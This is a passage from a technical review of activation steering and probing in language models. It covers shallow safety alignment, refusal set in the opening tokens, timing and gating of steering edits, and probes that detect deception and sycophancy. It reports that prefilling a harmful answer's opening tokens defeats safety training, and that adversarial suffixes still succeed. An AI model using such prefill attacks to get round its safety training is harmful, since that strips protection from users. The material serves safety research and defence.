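As the earlier example of a 12-token prompt showed, a single edit can affect later tokens both through the altered keys and values and through the words it changes. The changed words alone can be enough. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, on 330 harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of them, respectively. When each answer was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, without any edit to the activations. The models had learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by instructions.

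Conversely, when Qi and colleagues began the safety-trained models' answers with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

### Safety training and the first tokens

These results led Qi and colleagues to argue that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They measured this by running a safety-trained model and its base version on the same harmful answers and comparing their predictions at each position k:

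KL(k) = Σ p(w) · log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p and q are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to each possible next token w. The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example answers almost never begin with harmful text and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets no practice in recovering from a harmful opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead blames token-by-token training, arguing that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction.

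That does not make shallow training inevitable, because later methods have produced deeper effects with token-by-token models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression of unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found that divergence from the base model stayed high throughout its safety data. High divergence shows that the predictions changed, but not that the model would recover from a harmful opening. The curriculum study provides more direct evidence because its models also resisted attacks that supply the opening words.

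The original finding still describes much ordinary safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) builds on it with a method that makes the model write an assessment of the request before it decides. The effect of this training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. A model with shallow safety behaviour can still represent harm late in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at those tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the longer the answer had run.

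Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that reasoning models seldom reconsider whether to refuse during the long passage of thinking they write before answering. In four open models, a probe on the first thinking token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe scored a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance 84% to 95% of the time. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

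Ri and colleagues then cut the thinking off after the first 20% and sampled eight final answers from each fragment. Answers from the same fragment usually agreed on whether to refuse, with about as much variation overall as if 94% had agreed in every fragment. An edit near the end of the prompt therefore acts at about the point where the decision forms, while an edit late in the thinking would have to reverse a decision that the model rarely changes by itself.

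Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, tested an edit at the start of the thinking. They studied reasoning models made by training Llama and Qwen models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On harmful requests, the activations along a refusal direction stayed close to those of ordinary chat models until the end of the prompt, then dropped at the first generated token. The table shows the share of harmful requests on the StrongReject benchmark that the models fulfilled after different changes at that token:

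| Change at the first generated token | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| One forced word, such as "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Refusal direction added | 15.0% | 7.4% |

The forced word worked about as well as the added direction, which again suggests that the opening words account for much of the effect. The size of the drop in the activations poorly predicted how much the edit would help. Relative to the signal's overall size, the drop was over nine times larger in the 8B model than in the 7B model, but the added direction cut harmful answers by about 30 points in the 8B model and 34 in the 7B model.

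Yang and colleagues also trained a single artificial token to make the model safer. It reduced harmful answers to 4.8% in the 7B model and 2.2% in the 8B model when placed right after the prompt. A version placed before the prompt left both models worse than with no token, with harmful answers at 64.9% and 41.9%. The two versions had the same training settings, which may have suited one position better. The token after the prompt also raised errors on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7B model. It was weaker against deliberate attacks, and prompts with an optimised adversarial suffix still succeeded 25.3% of the time against the 8B model.

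### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu studied brief edits systematically. Their method, Prefix Steering, steers the last prompt token and optionally the first few generated tokens, then stops. The idea comes from prompting, where an instruction such as "respond politely" is present only at the start but influences the whole answer because later tokens attend to it. Zhu and Zhu asked whether editing an existing token could have the same effect on an attention head as adding a new token.

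They prove that it can, under restrictive assumptions. Suppose a head gives the last prompt token a weight of 3, before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, and would give an added instruction token a weight of 1. To replace both, the edited token needs a weight of 4 and a value that is three quarters its own and one quarter the instruction's:

4 · (¾ v_last + ¼ v_instruction) = 3 v_last + v_instruction

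The head then computes exactly what it would have computed with the instruction present. One edit can set both the weight and the value if some direction changes how strongly the token attracts attention without changing its value. The edit moves the token's vector part of the way towards the instruction's, which sets the value, and then adds enough of that direction to set the weight.

The proof covers one head in one layer and holds everything else fixed, including the vectors of the other tokens and of the token that is attending. It omits normalisation and the model's encoding of word order. When a model generates an answer, the attending token changes at every step. The match stays exact for some of these changes. For the rest, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match is exact. Longer instructions and more steered positions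 generally make the match harder to preserve. Measurements in OLMo 3 7B, with the omitted steps included, followed this pattern.

The theorem shows that a suitable edit exists for a particular prompt and instruction, but not that an ordinary steering vector is that edit. Zhu and Zhu found only partial agreement between their constructed edits and difference-in-means vectors, and an exact edit may not exist for a whole layer with many heads. The case for Prefix Steering therefore depends on the experiments.

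#### Four models and five tasks

Zhu and Zhu tested Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B on five tasks. Three concerned the content or tone of the answer: refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment and being polite. The other two asked for the final answer to a mathematics problem either inside a box or as plain text. They measured control as the share of answers that a judge model classified as showing the target behaviour. They measured capability as accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, or, for the formatting tasks, on the mathematics problems.

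They used difference-in-means vectors and two ways of applying them. One was ordinary addition. The other, COAST, turns the activation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing its length. For each model and task, they picked the layer and strength on 50 separate examples, taking the setting with the most control that kept at least 80% of the unsteered capability. These were the overall patterns:

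| Method | Control | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| One token | often most of what full steering achieves | usually the best preserved of the steering schedules |
| Five tokens | generally stronger than one token | somewhat lower than with one token |
| Full steering | strongest in some cases | often clearly lower than with a short prefix |
| Prompting | good for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, weaker than steering for safety and plain answers | competitive with short prefixes |

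Zhu and Zhu show these results only in charts, so the pattern is clearer than the size of the differences. On OLMo 3 7B, they also compared short prefixes with steering that faded gradually and with two methods that adjusted the strength at each token. Several of these achieved more control on some tasks, but none consistently improved both control and capability.

Full steering may have done worse partly because of the strengths tested. For ordinary addition, Zhu and Zhu tried only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical size of an activation. If full steering needed 0.3, then 0.1 was too weak and 1 was too strong. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because short prefixes also did well with COAST, where the settings were closer together. A separate weakness is that the safety task contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused too readily would still score well on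 control. The capability test would detect refusals of multiple-choice questions, but not of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The formatting results are the most surprising because an edit at the end of the prompt affected the last line of the answer, after the model had worked through a whole problem. Steering also worked better than prompting for the plain-text format, even though the models apparently tend to put mathematical answers in a box. The vector was well suited to this task because Zhu and Zhu built it at the last prompt token, from the difference a formatting instruction made there.

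This looks like evidence that altered activations can carry an effect independently of the generated text, since a calculation need not mention how the answer will be formatted. But the edit could also have changed the style of the calculation, which could then have influenced the last line. Zhu and Zhu don't settle which explanation is right, but two controls would help to separate them. One would have an unsteered model write the final line after the steered calculation. The other would keep the edited activations but force the model to write the calculation it would have produced without steering.

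### Replacing many edits with one

A shorter schedule usually needs a stronger edit. Written as a formula, Zhu and Zhu's rule for how much stronger is:

β* = λ · (attention on all steered positions) / (attention on the chosen position)

Suppose a head gives three steered tokens weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and each receives the vector at strength λ = 0.1. If u is the change in a token's value when the strength is 1, the head's output changes by

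0.1 · (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) · u = 0.04u

Steering only the first token at strength β changes the output by 0.2β · u. The two changes are equal when β is 0.2, twice the original strength. Steering only the second token would require a strength of 0.4, because the head's attention weight on it is half as large.

The result is approximate, and the error depends on how strongly the vector changes the match between query and key. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared single edits of different strengths with steering 128 positions at strength 0.1. Averaged over 100 examples, the single edit at the strength given by the rule came closest to the attention output from steering all 128 positions.

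The rule gives no single strength for a whole answer. Under full steering, the number of steered tokens grows as the model writes, and the last prompt token usually receives a shrinking share of the attention. As this happens, β* rises with every token, but the single edit has one fixed strength. Attention heads also distribute their attention differently, so each would need its own β*.

A perfect match in one head's output would not make the model behave the same way under both methods. A token's vector also passes through the later layers at its own position. At the last prompt token, those layers determine the first word of the answer, so doubling the strength there doubles the direct push on that word. Full steering spreads its push over every word. Once the two methods produce different words, the model is continuing different texts and the assumption of fixed activations no longer holds.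 Matching full steering could also reproduce its damage to capability, which is the main reason to avoid full steering. Zhu and Zhu therefore used the rule to explain how strength and duration trade off, and chose the strengths by testing.

The rule fits some of the limits that Gao and colleagues measured. Before answers broke down, steering only the last prompt token could be 10 times as strong as steering the whole prompt in Gemma, and 16 times as strong in Llama. If breakdown depended only on the change in attention output, the last token would have been receiving about a tenth of the attention paid to the prompt in Gemma and a sixteenth in Llama, which is plausible. But the rule doesn't explain why steering all the generated tokens had the same limit as steering one prompt token, so steering evidently doesn't damage answers only through attention.

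### Steering a model into reasoning

Delaying an edit shows whether its timing matters or whether editing any single token would work as well. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were more active when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They told models to answer without explanation and boosted these features only at the first generation step.

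On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, boosting one feature raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 24.5% to 73.3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 79.3%, but the answers averaged 234 tokens, compared with 83 for the steered model's answers. In Llama-3.3-70B, boosting one feature raised accuracy from 46.7% to 88.8%.

He and colleagues repeated the edit on the 8B model at later steps, steering only one step each time. The benefit of steering a single feature fell sharply after the first step and soon approached zero, while the benefit of steering ten features faded gradually. The single feature's natural activity also peaks early in the answer and then decays quickly.

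The first generated token helps explain the result. Without steering, the most likely first tokens were a dollar sign and numbers such as "16". With steering, the most likely was "Let", which often begins a worked solution. Some direct answers were only about three tokens long, so an edit at the fourth step would come after the model had finished. The experiment is good evidence that an edit has to come before the model commits to an answer, but weaker evidence for a special window in the model's internal processing, because a late edit had so little answer left to change.

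He et al. did not test whether forcing the word "Let" would work as well as the feature. That comparison would be worth making because adding "To" to the prompt recovered most of the gain from Sinii et al.'s last-layer vector.

Starting a behaviour may also require less steering than preventing it. To suppress reasoning in Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues reduced 25 features throughout the prompt and the answer, and accuracy with step-by-step prompting fell from 61.1% to 12.1%. They did not try suppressing the features only at the start, so it is unclear whether they needed to do so throughout.

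### Steering just before the verb

Some behaviours are not settled by the opening of the answer. A model chooses a tense each time it writes a verb, and Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, used this to study timing within a sentence. In one task, the prompt contained examples of sentences being repeated, and the model had to repeat "It is snowing." The researchers added a past-tense vector to Llama-3.1-8B at different positions:

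| Tokens steered | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Last prompt token | It is snowing. |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| Final token throughout generation | It was a day |

The successful edit during generation was applied at "It", the token from which the model predicts "is" or "was". One token later, the model had already written "is". Steering throughout generation also changed the tense, but then changed the rest of the sentence.

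In the case study, steering during generation worked more consistently than steering the prompt. Steering the prompt worked only when the model had to repeat a sentence and every verb token was steered. It failed when the model had to convert a sentence to another tense. Late or prolonged steering could make the text drift to another topic or break down. Klerings and colleagues tested only two tenses and three examples per task, so these results illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for a general rule.

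Their larger experiments, which steered at every generation step, show the same side effect. When the prompt allowed any sentence, the best settings produced the target tense in intact sentences 94% of the time for Llama and 96% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but the content often changed as well. For example, when asked for a single sentence, Llama wrote about a sunset over the ocean without steering and about a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present tense.

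The failure at the last prompt token seems to conflict with Zhu and Zhu's formatting results, where an edit at that position lasted through a whole calculation. Several differences could explain this. The examples in the prompt made the model more likely to copy the original tense, and a strength suited to repeated steering may have been too weak for a single edit. Klerings and colleagues also built their vectors from whole sentences that already had the tense, while Zhu and Zhu recorded theirs at the end of the prompt.

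The last prompt token is the best place to start steering a behaviour that the opening of an answer largely determines, such as refusing or starting to reason. The edit can extend to a few more tokens if the effect is too weak. A behaviour that the model chooses again in each sentence may need an edit before each choice. Klerings and colleagues could place their edits before the verb because they had labelled the words in advance, but a deployed system would have to detect the right moment as the model writes.

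## Deciding during generation which tokens to steer

A system that chooses which tokens to steer as the model writes makes a yes-or-no decision at each one. A gate m_t represents that decision, with a value of 1 if the system steers token t and 0 if it doesn't:

h′_t = h_t + m_t·α·v

Full steering sets every m_t to 1. The intervention budget is the fraction of generated tokens that a method may steer. Researchers set a budget to limit the damage to the text and to compare gates that steer equally often. A smaller budget saves almost no computing time, because adding a vector takes very little computation.

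### Random steering

The simplest gate picks tokens at random, regardless of the text. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steer each token with probability p, independently of the others. They call this Bernoulli steering, after the distribution of a single weighted coin flip. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, where the task was to continue toxic prompts without toxicity and neutral prompts with fear or sadness, and separate classifiers scored the continuations.

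On Llama, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of full steering's reduction in toxicity. For the emotions, steering 70% of tokens kept over 75% of the effect. In the toxicity test on Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered.

The best steering strength also rose as the budget fell, so steering a few tokens strongly can partly replace steering many weakly. But Eshraghi and colleagues set the strength for full steering and kept it for the smaller budgets, so their results probably understate what sparse steering can do. Steering randomly chosen tokens is also a useful baseline, because a more elaborate gate is worth using only if it does better at the same budget.

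### Steering on a trigger

Conditional steering acts only when the activations meet some condition. Some methods check the condition once, on the user's question. This works for refusal, where the request itself is harmful or harmless, but it works poorly for truthfulness. In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) ran a truthfulness probe on the questions in TruthfulQA and got scores mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, too close together to show which questions needed steering. A question is neither true nor false, so the probe had little to detect until the model began to answer.

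Other methods choose which tokens to steer during generation. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) edits only the last token after each reasoning step, removing the activation's component along the steering direction and then restoring the activation's original length. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) edits only tokens whose activations look misaligned. With this method, the total change to the activations stayed roughly constant as the steering coefficient rose, while with ordinary steering it kept growing. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) sets a gate once at the last prompt token and then adjusts the steering strength at each token.

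Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) comes from Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*. It steers the tokens that show least of the desired behaviour:

s_t = h_t·u, and m_t = 1 if s_t ≤ τ

Here u is the steering direction, with its sign chosen so that a larger s_t means more of the desired behaviour. The threshold τ comes from separate calibration texts and controls how often the gate opens. For a budget of 0.5, τ is near the median of s_t.

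CFP has no memory. It treats one stray word in an otherwise calm passage exactly like the fifth stray word in a row.

### How CLABS uses the recent past

Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), from the same paper, adds a memory. At each token, it takes these steps:

1. Measure the alignment s_t as CFP does, and standardise it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the calibration texts: ŝ_t = (s_t − μ)/σ.
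2. Subtract it from a target level s*: e_t = s* − ŝ_t. A positive error e_t means that the token falls short.
3. Update a running average of the errors: ē_t = (1 − β)·ē_{t−1} + β·e_t. The memory rate β sets how fast old errors fade.
4. Compute the steering probability, cutting it off at 0 and 1: p_t = p₀ + κ_p·e_t + κ_i·ē_t.
5. Steer with probability p_t.

The gain κ_p scales the response to the current error, and κ_i scales the response to the accumulated error. Calibration sets the base probability p₀ so that the gate meets its budget.

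Suppose p₀ is 0.2, κ_p is 0.1, κ_i is 0.3, β is 0.2 and there is no accumulated error. The first token has an error of 1. The running average becomes 0.2, and the steering probability is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.36. The table shows what happens next if the error persists or disappears:

| Token | Error stays at 1 | Error falls to 0 after the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
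| 3 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

A lasting error would eventually raise the probability to 0.6. In practice, successful steering reduces the error and the probability falls again.

These gains make the effect of the memory easy to see, but Eshraghi and colleagues gave it much less weight in their experiments. They set κ_p to 1.0 and κ_i to 0.2, so the current token's error had five times the influence of a fully accumulated error of the same size. With those settings, CLABS is closer to CFP than its design suggests.

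### Comparing gates at equal budgets

The main experiment again used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with toxicity, fear and sadness as targets. Every method used the same steering vector, layer and strength. The actual share of steered tokens stayed within 0.04 of the budget, so no gate got better results by steering noticeably more often.

CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour more than any other gate on both models and all three targets. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of random steering or of gates that chose tokens where the model was uncertain. On the emotion targets, CLABS kept 89% to 92% of the effect of full steering while steering about half the tokens. The gates' effects converged at larger budgets because nearly every token was steered.

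To measure the cost, the researchers applied the toxicity vector to Gemma while it answered ordinary instructions. Two judge models compared each answer with the unsteered one. These are the results at a budget of 0.5:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred to unsteered, GPT-5 mini | Preferred to unsteered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| Chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
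| Chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Where the model is uncertain | 28.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |

Text steered with CLABS was almost as fluent as unsteered text, but the method had side effects. When the researchers steered Gemma towards fear at the same budget, the judges preferred the CLABS answer only 44.6% and 46.2% of the time.

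Most of the benefit comes from responding to the current error, and the memory adds only a little. In a separate test on Gemma at a budget of 0.5, a gate with a constant probability reduced toxicity by 0.12. Responding to the current error raised the reduction to 0.21, and adding the memory raised it to 0.24, with standard deviations of about 0.02. CFP is simpler and nearly as good except at small budgets.

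Methods with equal budgets could also make edits of different sizes. After each push, the researchers limited the activation's component along v to between 0 and 40. For toxicity on Gemma, the push was −35 along a direction pointing towards toxic text. Ignoring a further step that restores the activation's length, components of 30 and 5 would both end at 0, so the first token moves by 30 and the second by 5. CFP and CLABS pick tokens with large components, so they probably made larger edits than random steering. That may explain some of their advantage in reducing toxicity, but not their better fluency.

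A more practical limitation is that all methods used the same steering strength. Full steering nearly doubled perplexity, which suggests that this strength was too high for these instructions. A fairer comparison would be between CLABS and full steering at a lower strength that changes behaviour as much as CLABS does.

#### What the stability theorem covers

A gate that responds to its own effects could overshoot, switching between too much steering and too little. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS avoids this under certain conditions, but only for a linear model of how alignment responds to steering:

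ŝ_{t+1} = φ·ŝ_t + (1 − φ)·b + g·m_t + noise

φ is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, b is the level without steering, and g is the effect of one push. With the gains used in the experiments, the condition for stability reduces to g ≤ φ. When this holds, the expected error settles at a constant value instead of growing. For a given p₀, the memory makes that value smaller but not zero.

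A real model's response may not be linear, since one push can change a word and send the text in a new direction. The theorem also assumes that p_t never reaches the cut-offs at 0 and 1. With a κ_p of 1.0, an error range of about one standard deviation takes p_t from 0 to 1. If alignment is roughly normally distributed, at most about 40% of tokens fall inside that range. The theorem is a reason to expect the controller to behave sensibly, but evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

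### Adjusting the strength at each token

A system can vary the strength of steering instead of switching it on and off. Zhu and Zhu compared short prefixes with a rule that sets the strength to 12·(1 − probe score), where the probe measures the desired behaviour. A token scoring 0.9 gets a strength of 1.2, and a token scoring 0.2 gets 9.6. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds this kind of scaling to existing steering methods and reports a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping the model useful. A system can also use a gate to choose when to steer and a scaling rule to set the strength.

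Other rules limit the strength to protect the text. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) scales its vector to limit the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without steering. *SteerCheck* (2026) gives a useful approximation for small edits of strength c:

KL ≈ ½·c²·vᵀFv

F describes how sensitive the output is to changes in the activation. Rearranging gives the largest strength that keeps the divergence within a limit κ:

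c_max = √(2κ / vᵀFv)

With κ = 0.1, the maximum steering strength is 1 at a token where vᵀFv is 0.2, and 2 at a token where the output is a quarter as sensitive (vᵀFv = 0.05).

A cap like this can block the change that steering is meant to produce. If steering raises the probability that an answer starts with "Sorry" from 1% to 90%, the KL divergence of the steered distribution from the unsteered one is at least 3.8, far above a cap of 0.1. Capping the total divergence over the whole answer is more flexible. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) penalises this total, which equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token. One large change at the start can then receive the same penalty as many small ones spread over the answer.

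*SteerCheck* makes another kind of equal-budget comparison. It sets the strength of each steering vector so that all of them change the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11. Applying this method to gates would show whether CLABS still does better than random steering when both change the model's output equally.

*Steer Where It Matters* (2026) sets its cap by uncertainty, allowing stronger steering where a vision-language model is unsure of the next token and weaker steering where it is confident. Uncertainty worked poorly as a gate in the experiments on toxicity and emotion, probably because a model can be unsure about a word that has nothing to do with the behaviour. It makes more sense as a cap when a different signal is used to decide whether to steer, though the cap still allows the least correction where the model is confidently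 wrong.

### Going back and regenerating

A gate that reacts to a bad token may act too late, because the token is already part of the text. Cheng and colleagues address this by backtracking. After each token of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer, their method averages the scores of probes on 24 attention heads to estimate the chance that the answer has gone wrong. If the estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, the method deletes the last 10 tokens and generates again from there, steering every new token with a strength proportional to the estimate.

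They scored answers to TruthfulQA by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5% |
| Steer after the alarm without going back | 62.1% |
| Start steering right after the question | 72.6% |
| Steer every generated token at a fixed strength | 76.1% |
| Go back 10 tokens, strength set by the probes | 80.6% |
| Go back 10 tokens, fixed strength | 82.1% |

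Steering after the alarm was worse than not steering. Once the model has written most of a false claim, steering towards truthfulness can't remove it. Going back to earlier tokens solved this problem. Adjusting the steering strength lowered the score slightly, although it helped on multiple-choice questions.

The main benefit of backtracking over steering every token was that more answers were informative, at 85.8% compared with 80.6%. Both methods made about 94% of answers truthful. Because backtracking deletes tokens, a live system must hold back its latest words until they are no longer at risk of deletion. Backtracking also requires reliably detecting when to intervene, the same problem that arises with deployed monitors.

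### One early push or many

Prefix Steering often gets most of the effect of full steering by steering only the last prompt token, while CLABS can steer half or more of the answer's tokens. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Zhu and Zhu chose a separate strength for each duration, whereas the comparison of gates held the strength fixed. A strength that suits steering half the tokens is probably too weak when only one token is steered. Neither study tested the other's method.

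One possible explanation is that the opening of a response settles some behaviours, such as refusal, so steering once would be enough. Toxicity and fear can appear in any sentence, so they would also need steering at later tokens. For refusal, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) steers only the first token during generation, on the grounds that this token largely determines what follows.

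The coin-flip experiments allow a partial test. Eshraghi and colleagues also tried a version that steers only an opening block of tokens, flipping one coin per answer to decide whether to steer the block at all. The table compares it with random steering on Gemma:

| Tokens steered | Share of generated tokens | Drop in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 32, in 90% of answers | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
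| Random 30% | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 64, in 90% of answers | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| Random 50% | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random 90% | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

For toxicity, steering the first 32 tokens produced 87% of the effect of steering nearly all of them, and steering the next 32 added nothing. Toxicity thus behaved like a stance taken at the start, although under the explanation it would belong to the other group. For fear, steering the first 64 tokens instead of 32 nearly doubled the effect, so the model did not keep up the tone of the first 32 tokens without further steering.

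Steering the opening did at least as well as scattering the same number of pushes over the whole answer, although the differences are within one standard deviation. The results therefore don't show that the pushes have to come late, even for fear. The number of pushes seems to matter more than their position, at least at this strength. A stronger push at the start might produce the same amount of fear.

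Zhu and Zhu's tasks also fit the explanation poorly. Positive sentiment and politeness are matters of tone, much like fear, but short prefixes worked well for both. Their judge gave each answer a single label, so a warm opening may have been enough to determine it. The formatting results are harder to explain this way, because the behaviour appeared only in the last line. For now, the safest conclusion is that steering should be early by default, and later only for behaviours where that has been shown to help. False claims are an exception, because the best time to steer is just before the claim, wherever it comes in the answer.

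An experiment could settle the question by comparing five schedules in the same model: the last prompt token only, the first 32 generated tokens, random tokens, tokens chosen by CLABS, and all tokens. Each schedule would use its own best strength under a common limit on total KL divergence. The targets should include refusal, final-answer format, toxicity and fear, and the answers should be several hundred tokens long. Most importantly, the researchers would score each stretch of the answer separately. If the explanation is right, the effect of a single push will last to the end for refusal but fade after the opening for fear, and CLABS will restore it in the later stretches. If a well-tuned single push works in every stretch for every target, the earlier advantage of repeated steering came from making the single push too weak.

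## Where and when probes read best

Steering on a trigger and backtracking after an alarm both depend on a probe that recognises the behaviour. Building one requires choosing which layers to read and how to combine many token scores into one decision.

### Accuracy at different depths

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the deception examples, the assistant began to state the same true fact under either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. In the high-stakes examples, users described either serious or trivial situations. In the sycophancy examples, the assistant either repeated a user's false belief or gave the correct answer.

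They measured accuracy as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random example with the behaviour above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They tested a difference-in-means probe at every layer on held-out parts of the training data and kept the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. The table gives the best result among five kinds of probe at that layer:

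| Behaviour | Chosen layer | AUROC on familiar data | New data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | Identical answers in honest and deceptive settings | 0.992 |
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | Role-played lies | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.996 | Real conversations | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.976 | Arithmetic | 0.879 |

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours become readable at deeper layers. The evidence for this order is thin, because the deception probe's AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Layer 12 had the highest AUROC, but only by a few thousandths, so layer 20 would have worked almost as well.

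The kind of data mattered far more than moving the probe a few layers. AUROC also understates the loss on new data, since a deployed probe must keep false alarms rare. With a threshold that flagged 1% of the low-stakes examples, one high-stakes probe caught 94.4% of the high-stakes examples in familiar data but 7.3% in real conversations. Another layer might have transferred better, but Bajwa and Poesio used training data to choose the layers and did not repeat the sweep on the new datasets.

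Probe accuracy levelled off in a larger model too. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave 100 mildly awkward requests to Llama-3.3-70B, which responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer. A probe at the last prompt token predicted which requests these were with a balanced accuracy of 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, where chance is 0.5. Accuracy then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76 of 80.

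Some of that accuracy comes from the prompts. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model that had written none of the responses, because ambiguous requests tend to get clarifying questions and even a small model represents ambiguity. Accuracy on the larger model plateaued 14 points higher, though Jalal-Kamali notes that the larger model may also represent the prompt in more detail.

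### The layer to read and the layer to change

Jalal-Kamali chose layer 40 for steering because it was on this plateau and left half the network to process the edit. Adding a difference-in-means vector there, at strengths from −12 to 12, moved the share of clarifying questions on 50 held-out requests from 0% to 86%. The share without steering was 40%. Activations at that layer typically had a length of 12.1, so the longest added vectors were about as long as the activations.

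Removing the direction at every layer reduced clarifying questions from 42% to 18% on one half of the requests and from 46% to 10% on the other. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The model clearly uses this direction, but the experiment doesn't show that the best layer for steering can be found from a plateau in probe accuracy, because accuracy was almost the same over 40 layers and Jalal-Kamali steered at only one of them.

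Studies that searched for both layers in the same model often found them far apart. Bajwa and Poesio chose the block of five layers where steering had the most effect:

| Behaviour | Best layer to read | Best block to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied three multimodal models. The best layer for reading ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 in relative depth, while the best layer for steering was always between 0.48 and 0.74. A selector based on separation could therefore pick a poor steering layer, as in Billa's tests.

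The early steering blocks in Llama may partly reflect how Bajwa and Poesio measured steering. They showed the model a transcript, steered only the transcript's tokens and then asked whether the behaviour was present. The model answers from the last token of the question, which has to get information from the transcript through attention. After the block where this happens, steering the transcript's tokens can't change the answer. The early blocks may show where the model gets the information, not where its own behaviour is easiest to change.

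The tests on generated text support this caution. On real conversations, the strongest high-stakes steering moved the model's yes-or-no answer by more than the gap between trivial and serious transcripts. But a judge's rating of how gravely the model's replies treated the situation rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10, compared with a rise from 4.1 to 7.5 on familiar prompts.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* proposes a simple rule for the gap between the two layers:

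steering effect at layer L ≈ readability at L × room left after L

Readability is the probe's accuracy above some minimum, and the room left for steering to take effect depends on how many layers remain. Suppose that readability in a 32-layer model is 0.10 at layer 8, 0.30 at layer 16 and 0.35 at layer 28. Multiplying readability by the number of layers left gives 2.4, 4.8 and 1.4, so steering would work best at layer 16, even though layer 28 is the easiest to read.

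The rule is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper fits two thresholds separately for each model to predict a single layer. Its prediction was still off by nine layers in MiniCPM, where a probe read best at layer 10 and steering peaked at layer 19. The rule also can't account for trained vectors, since those of Sinii and colleagues worked well even in the first layers.

### Why readable information can go unused

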